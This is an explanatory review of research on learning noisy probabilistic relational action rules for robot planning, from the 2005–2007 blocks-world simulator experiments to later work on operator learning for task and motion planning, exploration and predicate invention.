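The simulated world held twenty blocks in five sizes and five colours. Size affects how stable a stack is and how well the gripper can hold a block. Colour has no effect, and Zettlemoyer and colleagues included it in 2005 as a distraction for the learner.

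The robot has two actions. *Pickup(X)* centres the gripper above X, lowers it until it hits something, closes it and raises it. *Puton(X)* centres the gripper above X, lowers it until it meets pressure, opens it and raises it. Both actions always run, even when they make no sense. The predicate *on(X, Y)* is true when X exerts a downward force on Y, and the program reads this directly from the simulator.

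To create each training example, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling placed the blocks at random, sometimes with one already in the gripper, then tried a random action and recorded the result. Training sets had 200 to 1,000 examples.

The planner then had ten steps to build tall stacks, with the average height of the blocks as its reward. It used sparse sampling, a method published by Kearns, Mansour and Ng in 2002. The planner uses the learned rules to sample possible futures from the current state, building a tree a few steps deep. It calculates each state's value as the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows, and takes the action with the highest value.

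Noise is awkward for such a planner, because a noise outcome gives it no next state to look at. The authors had it pretend that nothing had changed and multiply the resulting value by 0.75. If *V(s)* is the value of staying in the current state, an action is then worth

$$\sum_i p_i V(s_i) + p_{\text{noise}} \cdot 0.75\, V(s)$$

apart from the reward for the present step and the discount. Suppose staying put is worth 12 and a successful move leads to a state worth 14. Noise is then worth 9. If the move succeeds four times in five and otherwise ends in noise, it is worth 13, so the planner tries it. If it succeeds only half the time, it is worth 11.5 and the planner would rather do nothing.

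Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling called this scaling "only a guess". They pointed out that a collapsing tower is bad for a robot building stacks but may be just what is needed to get all the blocks onto the table. They had argued for learning a model because it could serve many goals, but stacking was the only goal they tried in the simulator, and a scaling of 0.75 suits that goal well.

### The rewards

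Doing nothing for ten steps earned an average total reward of 9.2. A human expert directing the gripper averaged 16.2, and lost some reward to accidents. The authors plotted four versions of the learner against the size of the training set, and described a fifth only in words:

| Version | Concepts available | Noise outcomes | Deictic references | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned concepts | Invented by the learner | Yes | Yes | Approached the human's |
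| Hand-engineered concepts | Six supplied by hand | Yes | Yes | Similar |
| Without noise outcomes | The same six | No | Yes | About the same as doing nothing |
| Restricted language | No *above*, *topstack* or *height* | Yes | Yes | About the same as doing nothing |
| Without deictic references (not plotted) | Full language | Yes | No | Planner never tried to act |

The most impressive result is that the learner did as well with concepts it invented as with the ones the authors supplied. It rediscovered all six: *clear*, *inhand*, *inhand-nil*, *above*, *topstack* and *height*. On small training sets it even did slightly better, perhaps because it also found a useful concept that the authors had not supplied. But each plotted point averages five planning runs for each of only three learned rule sets, so a slight difference may be due to chance.

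*Making sense of sensory input* (2019), a paper about a related rule-learning system, describes these experiments as showing that a more accurate model earns more reward. This slightly overstates the result. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling used reward because they had no separate measure of accuracy in the simulator.

### Two learned rules

The extra concept, which the authors named *onclear*, appears in one of the two learned rules they printed. That rule applies when the gripper is empty and the robot tries to pick up X, a small block at the top of a stack. Its references pick out the block under X, called Y, whatever Y rests on, called Z, and the table, T. (The printed definition of *onclear* has its arguments the other way round, which would put Y on top of X. The outcomes make sense only on the authors' reading.) The rule has three outcomes:

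| Probability | Change in the literals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| .80 | *on(Y, Z)* becomes false | The gripper lifts X with Y still attached below it |
| .10 | *on(X, Y)* becomes false | The gripper lifts X alone |
| .10 | *on(X, Y)* and *on(Y, Z)* become false, and *on(Y, T)* becomes true | The gripper lifts X, and Y falls to the table |

The gripper picks up both blocks four times in five, though one would expect it to lift only X. A person writing rules for this world by hand could easily have missed this.

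The other rule covers an attempt to put a held block, Z, on X when X is somewhere below a small block, Y, at the top of the stack. Z lands on Y with probability .62. Because a small block is a poor base for another, Z can also fall to the table, either alone (probability .12) or along with Y (.04). The remaining .22 is noise, which covers outcomes the rule does not describe.

Both rules are wrong in some of the cases they cover. If Y stands directly on the table in the *pickup* rule, then Z and T are both the table, and the last outcome both puts Y on the table and takes it off. In the *puton* rule, the outcome where Y falls removes *on(Y, X)*, which is right only if Y was directly on X. If another block was between them, the rule leaves Y on both the table and that block. These outcomes have probabilities of .10 and .04, so the errors probably don't affect the planner much.

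### How close is "near-human"?

Pasula and colleagues wrote that the rules performed "at near-human levels". They took this as a sign that neither the shallow planning nor the learning was limiting the robot's performance.

The human trial was informal, and Zettlemoyer and colleagues did not report how many runs it included. They pointed out that the expert had a clear advantage, because a person could see the whole three-dimensional scene, while the planner knew only which block was on which, how high each one was and how big. In that respect, the comparison understates how well the planner did.

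The task, however, was not demanding. Ten steps allow at most five rounds of picking something up and putting it down, and each successful round tends to raise the reward at once, so a planner that looks three or four steps ahead loses little. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling said the planner would not solve hard combinatorial problems but was good enough to tell good models from poor ones. The result therefore supports the learned rules for short plans but does not test them on long ones.

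The human score is also somewhat uncertain. In a draft of the journal article, *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic World Dynamics*, the text gives it as 13.375 and the graph's caption gives 16.2. The published article has 16.2 in both places. The human's gain over doing nothing would be 7.0 points with a score of 16.2 and about 4.2 with a score of 13.375.

The 2005 and 2007 papers also report the same findings under different settings:

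| | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per literal, α | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Noise constant, $p_{\min}$ | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
| Depth of planner's tree | 3 | 4 |
| Branching factor | 5 | 4 |
| Reward for doing nothing | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Reward with a human in control | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The two baselines use neither the learner nor the planner, so there was no reason for them to change. But the authors also described the four curves in nearly the same words and printed the same two rules with the same probabilities, without commenting on the match. The draft gives both sets of planner settings, in different sections.

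### Are all three extensions "essential"?

Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling concluded from the failed versions of the learner that noise outcomes, deictic references and the richer concepts are all essential for modelling the simulated world. The evidence is strongest for noise outcomes. Without them, the learner had to find an explicit outcome for every change in the data, including every collapse, and it overfitted badly even with all six concepts supplied.

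The test shows that the rules need concepts such as *height* and *topstack*, but not that the learner has to invent them, since the version with hand-engineered concepts did just as well. Invention matters when nobody knows which concepts to supply, but in the blocks world, unlike most domains, the useful concepts are well known.

The test of deictic references is the least informative. *Pickup(X)* names only X, so without references or constants a rule cannot refer to the object X was lifted from, and every successful lift counts as noise. The planner values noise at three quarters of staying put, so it would be expected to do nothing, and it did. The older, two-argument *pickup(X, Y)* would have been a fairer comparison, but the authors did not report trying it in the simulator. The test therefore shows that rules need some way to refer to other objects, but not whether deictic references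 are the best way.

All five versions were also variants of one algorithm. The authors did not run anyone else's learner in the simulator.

### What the learner was given

Nobody ran the learned rules on a real robot, and the simulator removed some of the hardest parts of a real robot's job, including perception. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling read the predicate *on* from the simulator's internal state, which avoided what they called the "pixels-to-predicates" problem, so the learner never saw a wrong observation. Although the rules are called noisy, the 2007 experiments tested only unpredictable effects. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) nevertheless lists the 2007 method as robust to noise in a comparison where noise means faulty observations.

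Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling chose the starting states so that the data would cover everything the learner needed to know. They acknowledged that this ignored the problem of exploration, which is how a learner finds useful examples for itself. A robot that tried random actions from wherever it happened to be might rarely see a tall tower, and so learn little about how one falls.

Some evidence comes from outside MIT. In *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules*, Lang and Toussaint learned rules of the same kind in a different simulator, where a humanoid robot handled several types of object, and used the rules to plan successfully. However, they replaced the MIT planner because it could take an overwhelming amount of computation to choose even one action.

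## What did Kaelbling's later operator learning keep and change?

Pasula and colleagues ended their 2007 article with plans for future work. They planned to handle partial observability, where the robot sees only part of the state. They suggested letting several rules apply in parallel to different aspects of a state, and assigning values to noise outcomes so that a planner could identify which ones to avoid. They also wanted algorithms that learn from examples as they arrive and explore the world to find useful ones. In the longer term, they hoped the robot would also learn its primitive predicates, such as *on*, and its motor actions, such as *pickup*, both of which they had supplied.

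Kaelbling's later research matches the list fairly well. She and her collaborators worked on exploration, learned predicates and partial observability, though parallel rules and values for noise do not feature in the papers described below. The biggest change, which is not on the list, was probably in how the rules were used. In 2007 they were the robot's only model of the world, but by 2021 they guided a planner that already had an accurate simulator.

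### Operators for a robot that has a simulator

A robot putting objects on a shelf has to decide what to do and exactly how to do it, including where to grip each object. Task and motion planning (TAMP) covers both decisions. Many TAMP systems search over symbolic operators for a promising sequence of steps, then look for grasps and positions that make it work. In all the popular systems, people wrote the operators by hand. *Learning Symbolic Operators for Task and Motion Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2021) presented LOFT, an algorithm that learns them from data. Kaelbling is one of the paper's five authors, who compared LOFT with other methods, including LNDR.

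LOFT starts with more than the 2007 learner had. It has a simulator that predicts exactly what any fully specified action will do, controllers such as *Pick* and *Place*, and a sampler for each controller that proposes continuous values such as grasps. A program computes the predicates from the continuous state. The robot could use these to plan without operators by trying every sequence of controllers, but that would usually take far too long.

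Although the simulator is deterministic, the operators LOFT learns are probabilistic. In the team's hardest test, Painting, a robot washes, dries and paints objects and then puts them in a box or on a shelf. The shelf has a ceiling, so the robot must hold an object from the side to place it there. For the box it needs a grasp from the top. An operator for *Pick* says nothing about the grasp, so it cannot predict which kind of hold will result. One learned operator begins like this:

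```
Pick(X) :  HandEmpty, OnTable(X)
    → .15 : HoldingTop(X), ¬HandEmpty, ¬OnTable(X)
      .38 : HoldingSide(X), ...
```

Silver and colleagues call such symbols "lossy" because they leave out details that affect what happens next. Some of the noise in the 2007 work may have had the same source, since *on* does not record exactly where one block sits on another. LOFT's planner can choose the missing detail, for example by sampling until it gets a side grasp, whereas a robot with a slippery gripper cannot choose whether to drop the block.

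### Three separate steps

LOFT handles each controller separately and learns its operators in three steps:

1. **Cluster the effects.** LOFT lists the literals that changed in each example and groups examples whose changes match once variables replace the object names. Every top grasp from the table goes into one cluster and every side grasp into another.
2. **Learn the contexts**, which the later papers call preconditions. For each cluster, LOFT takes the full symbolic state before an example and drops literals one at a time. A context earns ten points for each example it newly explains and loses one for each example where it holds but the effects differ. It repeats the search to find further contexts for the same effects.
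3. **Estimate the probabilities.** LOFT merges effects that share a context into one operator. An outcome's probability is the fraction of examples satisfying the context in which that outcome followed.

The scoring in the second step favours broad contexts, since one more correct example makes up for as many as nine wrong ones. That is reasonable for a guide, because the simulator will catch the mistakes.

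LNDR recomputes the outcomes and probabilities each time it tries a new context, and a change to one of the three can undo progress on another. LOFT learns the effects once and doesn't revise them.

Before planning, LOFT discards very unlikely outcomes and turns each remaining outcome into a deterministic operator. The *Pick* operator above becomes *Pick0*, which always gives a top grasp; *Pick1*, which always gives a side grasp; and so on. LOFT does not use the probabilities after this step.

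Silver and colleagues discard outcomes whose estimated probability is below a threshold, $p_{\min}$, which they set to 0.001. The 2007 paper used the same symbol for something unrelated, a parameter of the noise outcome. In two of Silver and colleagues' three experiments, the threshold could not have removed any outcomes. Those two experiments had only 126 and 152 training examples, so even an outcome that occurred once had an estimated probability of at least 1/152, or about 0.007.

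To solve a new problem, the planner combines deterministic operators into a skeleton, a list of controllers and objects with the continuous values left blank. It then fills in those values from the samplers and checks each result in the simulator, trying up to ten values for a step before it backtracks. If the skeleton contains *Pick1* and the sampler returns a top grasp, the planner samples again. If no values work, it looks for another skeleton.

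### LOFT against LNDR

The team collected demonstrations from 20 small problems in each domain, added the results of random actions, and tested every method on larger problems. In Cover, a gripper picks up coloured blocks and places them over targets on a line, and in Blocks, a robot builds towers.

| Domain | Average length of best plan | Training examples | LNDR training time (seconds) | LOFT training time (seconds) | Problems LOFT solved |
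|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 3 | 126 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Blocks | 8 | 152 | 6.6 | 0.12 | 94% |
| Painting | 31 | 2,819 | 328 | 16 | 100% |

LOFT trained about 4 times as fast as LNDR in Cover, 55 times as fast in Blocks and 20 times as fast in Painting. The gap in planning results was even wider in Painting, where the planner solved no problems within the ten-second limit using LNDR's operators. LNDR consistently learned one operator with the general predicate *Holding* where it needed two, one with *HoldingSide* and one with *HoldingTop*. The planner needed this distinction because the choice of grasp can decide whether a placement works up to four steps later. Silver and colleagues attribute this failure to local minima, a risk for any greedy search like LNDR's.

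The neural-network methods in the comparison and planning without operators also solved no Painting problems. LOFT's success depended heavily on the symbolic form of its operators, which lets a standard planner estimate how far each state is from the goal. Without those estimates, its success rate fell from 94 to 42 per cent in Blocks and from 100 per cent to zero in Painting.

LNDR was built to handle unreliable physics, but nothing in the experiment slipped or toppled at random, so its noise outcome was of little use. LOFT has no noise outcome, and in the 2007 blocks world it would form another cluster for each new way a tower fell. Turning every outcome into a deterministic operator would also be risky there, because the planner could rely on a one-in-a-hundred outcome as readily as on the usual one. The comparison shows that LOFT is much better for planning with an accurate simulator,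 but it provides little evidence about which method would cope better with unreliable physics.

### Predicting only what the plan needs

LOFT still tries to predict every change in the symbols, as the 2007 rules did wherever they could. Kumar, McClinton and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict*, argued that this is often a mistake. In one of their tasks, a robot collects books from around a living room. When it moves towards one book, several other things may come within reach, and a different set of them each time. An operator that predicted all of these changes would fit one arrangement of the room and no other. Their method learns something closer to this:

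```
MoveToBook(A) :  no conditions
    → Reachable(A), and ¬Reachable(X) for every other X
```

The second part is often false, since other objects may well be in reach, but it cautiously keeps the planner from relying on them. This changes the frame assumption, because more may be true after the action than the operator predicts.

The learner works backwards through each demonstration to identify which changes are necessary. At the end, only the goal's literals are necessary. At each earlier step, the necessary literals are the next operator's context plus any later requirements that operator does not achieve. The learner then searches for a small set of operators that covers the necessary changes. Like the 2007 score, its objective balances fit against complexity, but fit now means reproducing the demonstrated plans, and complexity is the number of operators.

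In Painting, the new method solved 98.8 per cent of problems. LOFT solved 98.2 per cent with 2,500 extra examples of random actions, and none without them. In a cluttered version of Painting, where the robot can be next to many objects at once, the new method solved 99.2 per cent and LOFT solved none, even with the extra examples. The new method also solved 69 per cent of the book-sorting problems, and no other method solved any.

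The universal statement about *Reachable* is a step towards the quantified outcomes that Pasula and colleagues wanted, but it would not describe their example of a lost pedestrian, who ends up at one random place. Kumar and colleagues again assumed a deterministic simulator and complete observations, and listed randomness and partial observability among the next steps.

### Keeping the references and replacing the outcomes

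*Learning sparse relational transition models* (Xia, Wang and Kaelbling, 2018) was the most direct successor in its use of deictic references. Its model of pushing kept the references but replaced the symbolic outcomes with neural networks. When a robot pushes a block, references such as "the object above it" select the other objects that matter. A network then takes their sizes and positions and predicts where they will end up, with a variance for each prediction. This let the rules predict continuous quantities, which the 2007 rules could not.

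The later work also removed two awkward features of the older rules. A reference can now return a set of objects, so a rule can still apply when a block rests on two others. If several rules apply, the model uses the one with the most references, averaging any that tie, instead of falling back on a default rule.

Xia and colleagues compared their model with a single network that took in every object on the table. As they added irrelevant blocks, the single network's predictions got worse, while the accuracy of their model did not change. On a cluttered table, the single network did worse with 10,000 examples than their model did with 1,000. However, they supplied the reference functions themselves and left inventing new ones to future work.

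A similar idea has since appeared in deterministic planning. Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, describe a language, STRIPS+, in which *unstack(x, y)* becomes *unstack(x)* because the condition *on(x, y)* already determines *y*. The same reasoning turned *pickup(X, Y)* into *pickup(X)*. Their system goes further and learns operators from examples that give only an action's name, so it must infer which objects were involved.

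### Learning by setting goals

The 2007 learner received a batch of examples from carefully chosen starting states. *GLIB*, by the same five researchers who wrote the LOFT paper, describes how a robot could collect its own examples. The robot picks a combination of literals it has never seen, such as holding the blue block, and an action to try in that state. It plans how to reach the state using its current rules, which LNDR learns from the data so far. If it tries to pick up the blue block and fails because a purple one is on top, it can learn from this and earlier attempts that a block must be clear before the gripper can lift it. Even a flawed model is useful for exploration, as long as it produces plans to test. When the robot cannot find a plan, it takes a random action.

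The researchers tested the method in six domains, including a physics simulator in which the robot sometimes dropped blocks. In a world of locked rooms and keys, the method needed up to a hundred times less data than the other exploration methods. The robot still saw the complete state and was given its predicates in advance.

They also proved that this kind of exploration will almost surely lead to the true model. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates converge to the true probabilities as data accumulate, which they considered a mild assumption that their learners met. But LNDR's greedy search doesn't guarantee this convergence, so it is safer to read the theorem as a result about the exploration strategy than about LNDR.

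### Where do the predicates come from?

Silver and colleagues called it a "severe limitation" that LOFT needs a person to supply good predicates. When they withheld a few at random, performance soon deteriorated. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022), by Silver, Chitnis, Kaelbling and others, lets the robot choose the predicates. The 2007 learner kept a new concept if it improved the score for predicting the data. The later method instead uses demonstrations to estimate how long planning would take with a given set of predicates. Measuring planning time directly would take too much computation, since each trial would require training neural samplers and running the planner. Kumar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a robot can learn good predicates from data.

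The 2007 method takes predicates as given and learns what actions do to them. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) instead takes the robot's skills as given and derives the symbols from them. To plan a sequence of skills, a planner must check whether each skill leaves the robot in a state where the next can start. The symbols represent the sets of states used in these checks. A robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock needs only four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The same four facts are enough in a small grid and for a real robot with cameras and joints, as long as the skills work.

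Konidaris and colleagues proved that such symbols are enough to evaluate any plan made from the skills. They also had a real robot learn symbols from point clouds, map locations and joint angles, and then plan with them. One symbol meant that a cupboard door was open, which had to be true before the robot could take out a bottle. But the symbols had no variables, so what the robot learned about one door would not carry over to another. That kind of generalisation was the main reason for using relational rules.

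*From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), by Athalye, Kumar, Kaelbling and others, addresses the perception problem that the 2007 team avoided by using a simulator. It relies on vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on both images and text.

### Seeing only part of the world

Pasula and colleagues had called learning models of partially observable worlds one of their highest priorities, but this took much longer to address. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025), Curtis, Tang, Kaelbling and colleagues learned models for robots that cannot observe everything. Such a model has to describe what the robot will see and how the world is likely to start out, as well as what actions do. Each part is a short probabilistic program. A large language model proposes programs, and the system tests them against the data and returns feedback for another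 attempt.

Later work by Kaelbling kept the 2007 paper's preference for simple probabilistic models but replaced its hand-designed search operators with a language model's guesses. In toy problems, simulated grid worlds and two search tasks with real mobile robots, the new method could do better than either planning directly with the language model or copying demonstrations.

Others have made progress on learning symbolic operators from partial views. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares a new learner with an older one on images of a blocks world. When everything was visible, both correctly identified all 18 relevant parts of the action model. When the researchers hid random regions of the images, the new learner still found all 18, while the older one averaged 7.67.

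### How have others used and judged the rules?

Lang and Toussaint made the most thorough use of the 2007 rules outside MIT. In *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules*, first published in 2010, they kept the learner and built two new planners. One still builds a tree of possible futures but abandons unpromising branches early. The other, PRADA, converts the rules into a dynamic Bayesian network. It samples whole sequences of actions and estimates how likely each literal is to be true after every step, without following each possible future separately. The planners handled billions of possible states and solved problems that existing methods could not. Unlike LOFT, both planners use the rules' probabilities, which matters when a robot cannot control which outcome occurs.

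Recent papers treat noisy deictic rules as early work in a continuing line of research. *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* (2026) lists them alongside LOFT, which it criticises for learning each action in isolation and checking every predicate at every step of its search.

Jewett and colleagues, whose own method, OHCAM, appeared in August 2026, rated the 2007 learner, LNDR, as robust to noise but neither online nor scalable. Both criticisms are fair. LNDR learns from a batch of data, although *GLIB* ran it repeatedly as new examples arrived, and Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling expected it to need too much computation in more complex domains. OHCAM chooses its own experiments, and Jewett and colleagues tried it on a real robot arm. Its score still subtracts a fixed amount for each literal in a condition and a fixed amount for each wrong prediction,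 much as the 2007 score penalised literals and unexplained examples.

The same comparison includes a 2022 method by Chitnis, Silver, Kaelbling and others that, like LOFT, groups examples by their effects. Jewett and colleagues rated it scalable but not robust to noise, and gave the 2007 learner the opposite ratings. They use "noise" to mean faulty observations, but the ratings still fit the broader history, in which later methods became much faster partly by assuming a more predictable world.
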